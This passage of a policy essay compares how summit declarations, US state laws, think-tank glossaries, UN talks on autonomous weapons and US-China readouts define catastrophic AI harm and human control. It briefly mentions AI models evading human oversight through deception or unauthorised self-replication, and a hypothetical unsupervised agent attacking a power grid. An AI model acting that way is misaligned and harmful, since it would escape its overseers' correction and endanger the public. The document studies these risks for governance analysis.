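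The sentence doesn't specify when serious harm becomes catastrophic, or whether to measure harm in deaths, money or something else. "Potential" could mean a probability of one in ten or one in a million, and the victims could be a city, a country or everyone. The wording on causes is general rather than vague, since "deliberate or unintentional" covers both misuse and accidents.

Another passage in the Bletchley Declaration almost officially permits different readings. It suggests that governments might, where appropriate, classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". Every government that joined therefore had notice that others might draw the line elsewhere, which makes the declaration closer to Resolution 242 than to the case of the two ships called *Peerless*. But the declaration also gives a genuine reason for setting no numerical threshold, which is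 that the capabilities behind these risks "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". The reference to catastrophic harm seems to have been vague both because vagueness was convenient and because the concept was not yet well developed.

ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that some people wanted more specificity. A reader commenting on *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the wording stopped short of mentioning an AI takeover or human extinction, and gave it "maybe B+".

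### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Governments came closest to a definition at the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued a declaration, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement. Both appear in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers tied "severe" risks to what a model can do rather than how many people it might hurt. They named two capabilities: meaningfully helping non-state actors to develop, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or replicating without permission.

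Testing for a capability has a real advantage over counting casualties because an evaluator can do it before anyone gets hurt. But the ministers did not settle how much help is meaningful or when a risk becomes severe. They planned to identify thresholds with companies, academics and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this as the first time countries had agreed to develop shared risk thresholds.

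China sent officials to Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement. Brazil and Ireland, which had also joined the Bletchley Declaration, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories.

The statement from the Paris summit in February 2025, nine months after Seoul, sets no thresholds and does not mention severe or catastrophic risk (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Its signatories commended the earlier summits, noted "the voluntary commitments launched there" and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity". The listed signatories are 58 countries, including China, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

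The work of setting thresholds continued mainly inside companies. At Seoul, 16 of them, including at least one from China, had promised to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their frontier models. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), such frameworks now generally include tests for particular capabilities. The Seoul ministers had wanted a shared threshold, but each company chooses its own.

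The declaration from the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which the United States, the United Kingdom and China all endorsed, dropped the subject of catastrophic harm. The text published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), never uses the words "risk", "harm" or "safety". Its closest reference is a remark that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important". Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) found no concrete commitments in the declaration.

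| Summit | Wording on the gravest risks | Countries listed | US | UK | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | "severe risks", with two named capabilities and a plan for thresholds | 27 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris, 2025 | None | 58 | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None | 87 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

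The last two counts vary with the date. HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories for Paris, including organisations, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives 91 for New Delhi.

### Whether precise wording cost signatures

The table seems to show that more precise wording leads fewer countries to join. China joined the open-ended text at Bletchley but not the more specific one at Seoul, and the text with nothing about harm attracted the most countries. But four texts are a very small sample, and countries may have had other reasons for not joining.

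Paris does not fit the pattern. The American and British governments had both signed the more specific Seoul statement, so precision about severe risk cannot explain why they declined to sign the Paris statement, which had none. The United States had changed presidents between the two summits. Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters that Washington gave no immediate reason for not signing, although South Asia Times' *58 countries except US,UK sign Paris Summit statement for inclusive AI* (2025) reports that American officials warned against "excessive regulation". The British government told reporters that it would only sign what was in the national interest. It also objected to the statement's vagueness, complaining, according to HRD, that it lacked practical detail.

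China's absence from the Seoul ministers' statement is harder to explain. The British press release gives no reason and stresses that Chinese officials took part in the discussions. The ministers' statement does not include the leaders' promise to promote "democratic values", which Beijing would have been unlikely to sign. The two capabilities it names do not seem to have been the obstacle either, since China's own Framework 2.0, published sixteen months later, covers both weapons knowledge and runaway AI. China may have objected more to the plan to negotiate thresholds with Western governments than to the description of the risks. If so, a vaguer adjective would not have persuaded it to sign.

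Ireland's absence means little, since it belongs to the EU, which did sign. The host of the New Delhi summit wanted it to focus on development, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes the result as a shift from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits. According to Time, China was "all but absent" from the summit, yet it endorsed the declaration. Endorsing a declaration takes little effort if a government can do it while barely attending, so the long list of names is poor evidence that silence about risk builds agreement.

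Specific wording may therefore have cost one important signature, China's at Seoul. The record gives no good reason to think it cost any others.

### A fifth of a nation, or fifty people

Outside the summits, several people have proposed numerical thresholds for catastrophic harm. The highest comes from the American team in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, whose entry probably dates from a round in Munich in February 2025. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two teams proposed 20 risk terms at that round and then each defined nine of them.

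In the Brookings glossary, a catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do at least one of two things:

- permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's population
- make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable, immediately but not necessarily permanently

An existential risk has the same percentages, applied to the whole world. In rounded figures, the population test works out as follows.

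| | Population | One fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6.1 million | 1.2 million |
| United States | 340 million | 68 million |
| China | 1.4 billion | 280 million |
| World | 8.3 billion | 1.66 billion |

An event that permanently harmed 1.2 million people would count as catastrophic in Singapore but not in China, where that number is less than 0.1% of the population and far below the threshold. The United States could lose 60 million people without meeting the population test. China has about 17% of the world's people, which is below the world threshold for existential harm, so an event that killed everyone in China and nobody elsewhere would be catastrophic but, on population alone, not existential.

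The glossary's percentages come from *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith about American defence planning in the 1960s. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, concluded that to deter a Soviet nuclear attack, the United States had to be able to kill roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after suffering one. The percentages thus began as a level of loss that no government would risk, and most people would call a much smaller loss a catastrophe.

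The infrastructure test is far easier to meet because it sets no minimum duration. In April 2025, a power failure shut down almost the entire grid of mainland Spain and Portugal for several hours. Very few people died, but the outage may qualify as a catastrophe under a literal reading of the glossary, since much of both countries' infrastructure stopped working at once.

California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the bar much lower. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control appears in the law, which makes it one of the routes to a "catastrophic risk". The law defines that term as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also happen in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level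 help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or an act equivalent to a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in June 2025, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with no meaningful human intervention and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law.

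Researchers tend to set thresholds between those of the state laws and the glossary. Chin gives "several million fatalities" as an example of a catastrophe, along with severe disruption of the global order. He defines existential risk, following earlier writers, as a threat to "humanity's long-term potential". This is a different kind of test from the glossary's. If 1.7 billion people suffered permanent harm and the rest rebuilt, the event would meet the glossary's definition but perhaps not Chin's.

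In Chinese official texts, the closest phrase to "existential risk" comes from Framework 2.0, which calls for strict prevention of loss-of-control risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity". Tsinghua CISS reproduces the relevant passages in the second part of its glossary research, and they contain no casualty figure. The word "development" could make the phrase much broader, since a long economic setback harms development without threatening survival. The framework's principles for grading risk are based on where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread. They sort systems before any harm has happened, much as the Seoul ministers tried to do.

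Chinese regulators use numerical thresholds for ordinary disasters. Under State Council rules from 2007 on workplace and industrial accidents, the top grade starts at 30 deaths, 100 serious injuries or 100 million yuan (about $14 million) in direct economic losses. These rules are unrelated to AI, but they show that Beijing would have a domestic precedent if it wanted a low numerical threshold for AI.

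### One blackout under each definition

Suppose AI contributes to a winter blackout across three American states that kills 3,000 people and causes $40 billion in damage. This would be a disaster by any ordinary standard, with about as many deaths as the attacks of 11 September 2001.

The definitions also depend on what the AI did. In one version, criminals use a frontier model to help write malicious code and then run the attack themselves. In another, an AI agent attacks the grid without supervision. In a third, a power company's forecasting software makes a bad mistake, and there is no attack.

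| Definition | Is the blackout catastrophic? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | Undecided | It is "serious", but the text has no line above that |
| Seoul ministers' statement | Severe only if the model evaded oversight | Attacks on power grids are not among the named capabilities |
| American glossary | No | The dead are under 0.001% of Americans, and most of the country still has power |
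| California's SB 53 | Yes, in the version with the unsupervised agent | Deaths far exceed 50, but the cause must also fit |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Yes, in the version with the unsupervised agent | Deaths far exceed 100, but the cause must also fit |
| Chin | No | The example is several million deaths |
| Framework 2.0's phrase on humanity | No | Human survival is not in question |
| China's 2007 accident rules | Top grade, if it is an accident | Deaths are 100 times the threshold |

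Under the two state laws, the cause of a harm matters as much as its scale. If criminals direct the attack and use the model only as an assistant, neither law covers the deaths, because neither lists helping people with a cyberattack. Neither law covers the forecasting error either, unless the software is a frontier model that has escaped its operators' control.

Under the glossary, whether an event counts as a catastrophe depends partly on where it happens. If the same blackout hit Singapore, 3,000 deaths would still be only 0.05% of the population. But a power cut over most of the island would probably disable half the national infrastructure, so the event would count as a catastrophe even though the death toll was the same.

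On the damage scale that Stix and colleagues built for loss of control, a $40 billion loss scores 72, well above their threshold of 62 for "bounded" loss of control. But the term would apply only if someone had lost control of the AI.

An American official using the definition in California's law and an American expert using the glossary's could both promise to prevent catastrophic harm from AI, but only the official's promise would cover this blackout. Their Chinese counterparts would have to ask which definition each was using.

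### Competition over the definition

Some writers attribute these differences to rivalry. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, a commentary in China Daily, Tsinghua CISS researcher Dong Ting (2025) traces each power's vocabulary of AI risk to its strategy. She asks why the AI race continues as before when experts everywhere warn that AI could threaten human survival and governments sign declarations. She answers that defining AI risk has itself become "a new arena for international competition".

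She contrasts the uncertainty about AI with the measurable dangers of nuclear weapons, such as blast and radiation, and with climate change, which has indicators and a growing scientific consensus. She cites the American talk of frontier models and Europe's emphasis on ethics and "trustworthy AI", which extends its experience in regulating data. She presents China's slogan that AI safety is a "global public good" as a challenge to Western dominance. In her account, companies and academic professions also frame AI risk in their own ways. People then choose a story about risk first and work out afterwards which technical threats it implies, which reverses the usual order.

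According to Chin, official lists of AI risks differ by region. The EU's code of practice names four systemic risks, while China's framework divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise in its use. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) is far more critical, but it also finds that national interest shapes the concept. It argues that the Communist Party's political goals remain central to the Chinese state's view of AI safety, and that parts of this view are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

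But the theory has trouble explaining the thresholds. The glossary and California's law are both American, yet their casualty figures, 68 million and just over 50, differ by a factor of more than a million. National strategy can't explain a gap that wide inside one country. The purposes of the two texts explain it better. California's legislators wanted to know when a company should have to plan for a danger, and the glossary's experts were thinking about war between great powers. Dong could reply that legislators and security experts may also have interests, but if every definition counts as evidence of somebody's interest, the theory no longer predicts which definition anyone will choose.

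Chinese scientists with no obvious reason to promote Silicon Valley also use the vocabulary she treats as American. MIRI quotes Andrew Yao calling for attention to "existential risks" from AI, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences telling the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

A simpler explanation is that the science is unsettled. *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a "divisive and often confusing debate" over how to define and rank severe AI hazards. Chin finds that writers mostly discuss extinction in vague terms, without tracing the steps from today's systems to a disaster, and that the way they sort catastrophic risks seems "fairly subjective". People who don't know how a harm would happen will struggle to agree on its likely size, so two governments can differ over a definition without either of them manoeuvring.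 This does not refute Dong's argument, which starts from the same uncertainty.

Better science would narrow the disagreement over which disasters are possible and how likely they are, but people would still have to decide how many deaths make a catastrophe. The same was true of nuclear weapons, which Dong contrasts with AI. McNamara's analysts could calculate blast and fallout quite well, and they still had to choose a fifth of the population as the level that mattered. Governments that want a shared threshold for AI will have to negotiate one, as the ministers in Seoul intended. Dong considers a single framework for governing AI risk neither achievable nor necessary, and would let different national models compete and learn from one another. That may work for a chatbot's tone or a hiring algorithm, but it works less well for a harm that crosses borders, because the country that suffers it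 may not be the one that chose the threshold.

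## "Human control" in the UN talks on autonomous weapons

"Human control" has the longest diplomatic record of the three phrases. The United States and China now use it when discussing nuclear weapons and military decisions, but governments have argued over it since 2014 in talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict or ban particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

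### How everyone came to speak of human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" came from Article 36, a small British campaign group. In 2013 the British government was saying that its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 wanted to know what kind of control that was, since even a person who switches on a machine and walks away has some control over it. The group called for meaningful control over individual attacks. Diplomats took up the phrase in May 2014, at the first meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and most of them knew it by the time a formal Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) began work in 2017.

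States with opposed aims could all speak of human control because people control every existing weapon in some sense, if only by turning it on. Governments that wanted a treaty could say that fully autonomous weapons lack human control and should be banned, while governments that opposed one could say that their own weapons already had human control, so new law was unnecessary. Russia, for example, agrees that people should keep control but holds that each state should decide how. The word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" was meant to rule out the weakest kinds of control, but states never agreed how much control it requires.

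In 2019 the CCW's members endorsed eleven guiding principles for the talks. Under these principles, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, and "human-machine interaction" should ensure compliance with the law. They do not require human control as such. The word "control" appears only in the phrase "responsible chain of human command and control", which describes something armies already claim to have.

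### Judgment in the American directive

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use ...". American officials prefer "judgment" to "control" because a commander can exercise judgment before launch, while "control" suggests that someone steers the weapon afterwards. They told the GGE in 2018 that no single level of judgment suits every situation.

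The directive still sets specific requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes its requirement that a weapon complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input". If the way the system operates changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment.

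These rules may not last. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, and the government had not published one by late September, according to the Chinese news portal Ifeng.

### China's five features

China instead describes a weapon that nobody should have. In a working paper for the GGE in 2022, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five features that it had first listed in 2018:

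- lethality, meaning a payload large enough to kill
- autonomy, meaning no human intervention or control during the entire task
- no way to terminate the weapon once it has started
- indiscriminate effect, meaning that it kills regardless of conditions and targets
- evolution, meaning that it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but people must be able to suspend it at any time and use it in accordance with the law.

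The paper says that unacceptable weapons "should include but not be limited to" these features. On the most natural reading, a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, which leaves the category almost empty. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already forbids indiscriminate weapons. Armies also have reason to avoid a weapon that they can neither stop nor predict, because it might attack their own troops. A manufacturer could also take a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch.

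China can therefore support a prohibition that would cover few or none of the weapons it is likely to build. In the 1990s it bought the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches an area for radar signals and dives at the source without human approval. The Harpy attacks only radars and does not learn, so it lacks at least two of the five features. The ban that China's delegation endorsed in April 2018 was also limited to the use of fully autonomous weapons, which would leave states free to develop them.

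A more charitable explanation is that the fifth feature addresses a real danger, which the GGE's later drafts also address by requiring that a weapon not change its own mission through learning. China may also have wanted to avoid banning automated defences that many armies already had. But judging by its votes, China does not seem very eager for new law. In December 2023 it abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution that stressed the urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons, while the United States, which opposes a treaty, voted in favour.

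### The states that want a ban

Austria, Brazil and Pakistan are among the most active supporters of a treaty. Most supporters favour a two-tier approach that bans weapons people cannot adequately control and limits the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, wants the ban to include any autonomous weapon that a person's presence can trigger. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes amendments that would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. These weapons could not attack a civilian bus that carried soldiers in the morning, since it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

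For the ICRC, control partly means deciding in advance what a weapon may attack and where. This view is closer to the American directive than the slogans suggest. The main differences are over whether such limits should bind every state and whether any should be absolute.

### The chair's rolling text

In 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Supporters and opponents of a treaty could both accept this mandate because it left open what kind of instrument would result. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Dutch chair then developed a "rolling text", a draft he revised from session to session.

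The draft's central phrase was "context-appropriate human control and judgement", later changed to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It combines the campaigners' word, "control", with the American one, "judgement", and "context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the US directive's "appropriate levels". The November 2024 version prohibited weapons that operate without such control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Article 36 (2025) considered the link between human control and compliance with the law central to the whole draft.

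That link weakened in December 2025, when the chair moved the phrase from the section on existing law to the one on rules specific to autonomous weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The move matters because a state can refuse a new rule more easily than one that already binds it. The revised draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), says that such judgement and control "is needed" to comply with the law and that states "should" ensure it. Human Rights Watch objected in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) that the text no longer made clear that a lack of control warrants a prohibition.

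The same draft was quite specific about how to exercise control. It would have required states to limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. People had to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, or the weapon had to be able to destroy or disable itself. The draft left the headline phrase undefined, but anyone who accepted these requirements would have accepted a good part of a definition.

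### The words that states fought over

*The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) reports that the United States refused the term "human control" at the March 2026 session and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. The proposal would have shifted the standard from what a commander can make the weapon do to the commander's attitude. Many delegations rejected it. Some states also argued that concepts such as human control do not appear in existing humanitarian law. Pakistan replied that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet the challenges of this century.

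Delegates also disputed whether a weapon must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The chair had deleted such language by December 2025, but it was back in the draft report of July 2026. On 3 September, a day before the deadline, he acknowledged that some delegates saw no "shared interpretation" of certain terms, apparently these, and said he had added explanations. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he also said he had removed a paragraph on matters such as manufacturing because some delegations could not accept "shall", which sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened states' existing duties.

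On the last day, American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), relaying a Washington Post investigation, reports that one was a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. According to Ifeng's summary of the same investigation, the words "predictable" and "reliable" and a reference to ethical considerations were also deleted. This happened in a closed meeting. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

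A few hours before the GGE adopted its report on 4 September, the text still referred to control and human judgment. Turkey put its own reading of these terms on record, much as delegates had done with Resolution 242. According to the United Nations transcript of the meeting, Turkey's representative said that the terms create no standard beyond existing law and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. No other delegation spoke to disagree.

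### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which had to decide whether to begin treaty negotiations. Nearly 100 countries supported negotiating a binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026).

Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives a detailed account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* of how the wording changed over the last two days. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and later "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the text on the screen at about two on Saturday morning,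 states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and both were gone by half past three.

The conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia, and notes that the decision does not settle whether any future measures will be binding.

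### Two weapons under each reading

Suppose a sailor switches on a warship's automatic missile-defence system when an attack seems likely. The system tracks incoming objects, classifies some as threats and fires at them within seconds unless the sailor stops it. Such weapons are ordinary; by 2015 at least 30 countries had defensive systems with this kind of supervised automatic mode.

The second weapon is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. The operator marks a square ten kilometres on each side, sets the drone to look for armoured vehicles and launches it. It searches for up to two hours and attacks the first vehicle that matches this description.

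| Reading | Missile defence with a veto | Loitering munition in a marked area |
|---|---|---|
| US directive of 2023 | Passes, without senior review if it defends a crewed ship | Passes after senior review, if it keeps to the intended time and area |
| China's 2022 paper | Acceptable, since the sailor can stop it | Acceptable if the operator can call it off; otherwise unclear |
| ICRC proposals | Passes against missiles, with limits on use | Passes against tanks, with limits on use; banned if a person can trigger it |
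| Rolling text of December 2025 | Passes, with limits on targets, time and area | Passes with the same limits, and a self-destruct mechanism can replace recall |
| Human approval of each attack | Fails | Fails |

The strictest reading of "meaningful human control over individual attacks", in the last row, would outlaw automatic missile defence, which few supporters of a treaty want to do. Every other reading permits the system, but they differ in what the sailor must do. Under the American directive, the important judgment may be the decision to switch it on. Under China's paper, human control depends on the stop button, which is of little use if the sailor has three seconds and no information besides the system's own. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. A Pentagon review found that operators had been trained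 to trust the software.

The munition's operator has plenty of time to think before launch, but their information goes out of date. A tractor or an ambulance may enter the square an hour later. The directive and the rolling text deal with this by limiting time and area, although neither gives a maximum. A reasonable period might be two hours over a desert but less than ten minutes over a town.

China's categories of "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons leave a gap. A munition with no radio link is not "acceptable", because nobody can suspend it. But if it attacks only armoured vehicles and does not learn, it is not "unacceptable" either, unless any one of the five features is enough to put a weapon in that category. A Chinese diplomat could truthfully say that China supports banning weapons outside human control and still decline to say whether this munition is one of them.

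The GGE's final report defines the weapon but not human control. Its definition covers a system "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" and killing someone as a result, without an operator intervening. The chair stressed the word "capable", so a missile-defence system that can also hit crewed aircraft would probably still meet the definition even if a sailor can veto its attacks. He also distinguished between a particular formation that a commander has identified and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A munition that picks any tank in a given area falls within the definition. It is less clear whether the definition covers the same munition when a commander has ordered an attack on one known column, since its capabilities are the same in both cases.

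In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the legal scholar Aurel Sari finds a further problem with the definition. It covers any combination of weapons and components "operating together", where earlier drafts required them to be functionally integrated. If a munition gets its targets from a network of sensors, those sensors might count as parts of an autonomous weapon and need a legal review. The chair said the new wording meant the same as the old and avoided terms that delegations understood differently, but Sari doubts that the meaning is unchanged.

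### What a decade of shared vocabulary produced

The talks narrowed the disagreement. In 2014 states had no common description of an autonomous weapon, and by September 2026 they had adopted one by consensus. They agree that humanitarian law applies and that people, not machines, remain responsible. The drafts also moved the argument from control in general to targets, duration, area and deactivation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the September report as weaker than the progress made in the talks, but good enough to begin negotiations.

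The talks have not produced a binding rule, an agreed minimum of human control or a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. After twelve years, the United States still would not accept the word "control", though most other states regarded human control as the purpose of the talks.

Vague vocabulary is one possible reason, since it let governments postpone the choice between incompatible readings. The vagueness of "human control" looks mostly deliberate by the tests that separate deliberate openness from an immature concept. The United States has had a working standard at home since 2012, China has had a list since 2018, and delegations saw more precise wording and rejected it. Ifeng notes that some of the deleted safeguards resembled provisions of the American directive, so American lawyers very likely understood them. Washington was probably unwilling to let an international text hold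 it to standards that it could otherwise revise by itself.

The consensus rule is a rival explanation that better fits what happened in November. The words dropped that night, "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", were clear. Russia understood and rejected them, and the majority could have gone ahead under another voting rule. Consensus can still produce a treaty, as it did in 1995, when the CCW's members adopted a precise ban on blinding laser weapons, which few armies had much use for. It seems to fail when a powerful state wants to keep the weapon.

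The two explanations also overlap, because a chair who needs everyone's consent will look for wording that nobody objects to. On 3 September, Britain's delegate told the GGE that much of the material would lead to discussions elsewhere, including among lawyers and technical experts, about what its principles meant.

Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main campaign for a treaty, wants willing states to go ahead without the others if necessary. States did this in 2008, when they agreed a treaty outside the CCW that bans cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would remove the veto, but its members would still have to decide whether the munition over the ten-kilometre square is under human control.

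## The texts the United States and China issued on AI, 2024 to 2026

While diplomats in Geneva argued about "human control" over weapons, the American and Chinese presidents were discussing AI in similar terms. The phrase appears in official accounts of three of their meetings, in Lima in 2024 and in Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. The presidents did not sign a common text on AI at any of them. Each government published its own list of results or readout (an account of the meeting). These are parallel texts, like the two statements on Taiwan of December 1978, and where they differ, each side can later hold to its own version.

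### Lima, November 2024: the decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru. According to both governments' readouts, the leaders affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". An article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), traces this agreement to official talks on AI in May 2024. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years.

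The sentence clearly rules out a machine that decides by itself to launch a nuclear weapon. Neither government had publicly shown interest in building one, so both probably gave up little by making the promise.

The Lima sentence does not restrict the use of AI to detect incoming missiles, estimate their targets or recommend a response, because a president who then orders a launch still controls the "decision". Early warning is probably the most dangerous of these uses. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false because he distrusted the new system and expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. An officer whose software has been right for years might pass such a warning on, and the president would then control the decision but base it on false information.

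The sentence also leaves open when a person must decide. During a crisis, a leader could switch on a system that retaliates automatically if the capital is destroyed. A defender of such a system could argue that a human made the decision, only earlier, as a sailor does when switching on a warship's automatic missile defence.

The United States had already used more precise wording in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar promise that year. "Informing" covers early warning, and "executing" covers automatic retaliation. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to make a comparable commitment. The Lima sentence, six months later, covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.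 American officials knew the stronger wording, so the immaturity of the concept can't explain why they accepted a narrower commitment. Neither government has disclosed whether the Americans proposed "informing" in Lima and the Chinese refused it.

Chinese experts know about the gap too. According to the newsletter's summary of his views, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two governments to agree on red lines for AI within those systems, and to bring Britain, France and Russia into the consensus. Britain and France had already promised more than the Lima text requires, so agreeing on red lines looks like the harder and more useful part of his proposal.

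### Beijing, May 2026: "strategic stability"

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) announced that he and Xi had agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability", and the Chinese readout used the same phrase. In nuclear arms control, "strategic stability" usually means that neither side would gain by striking first, but the two governments used it to describe their relationship as a whole.

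The United States and China agreed to "strategic stability" in Beijing but meant different things by it. Zongyuan Zoe Liu compares the two governments' accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. She calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity" and argues that for Washington, stability meant enough calm to do business. The US fact sheet listed aircraft orders, farm purchases and new boards for trade and investment.

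China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, explained the phrase in more political terms. He said stability included keeping competition within "proper limits", respecting China's "core interests" and grounding the relationship in the three joint communiqués of 1972, 1979 and 1982, whose wording on Taiwan the two governments still dispute. The Chinese readout described Taiwan as the "most important issue" between the two countries, while the American fact sheet did not mention it.

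Liu worked from public documents, so each government could easily have learned the other's reading. That makes "strategic stability" a clearer case of constructive ambiguity than anything the two governments have written about AI. The American version in May based it on "fairness and reciprocity", whereas the Chinese list of results from Xi's visit to Washington in September has "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The title of the American fact sheet for that visit still mentions only a "fair and reciprocal" relationship. Going by Wang's explanation, adding "respect" gives Beijing a way to bring in its core interests.

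This affects AI because Beijing treats the AI talks as part of the larger relationship. On 28 September Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called dialogue on AI "an inherent element" of building strategic stability, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). If stability requires respect for core interests, and Taiwan is one of them, Beijing could suspend the AI talks over an arms sale to Taiwan and say that Washington broke the bargain first. Guo did not threaten this, but in July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of such sales. An American official who understands stability as risk reduction would see no connection between arms sales to Taiwan and the AI talks.

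The governments also described the AI talks differently in May. China's foreign ministry announced a "constructive exchange" on AI and an agreement to start an intergovernmental dialogue, without giving its scope. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. That agenda leaves out what either government might itself do with AI. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wider agenda before the summit with his advice to "check brakes before setting off".

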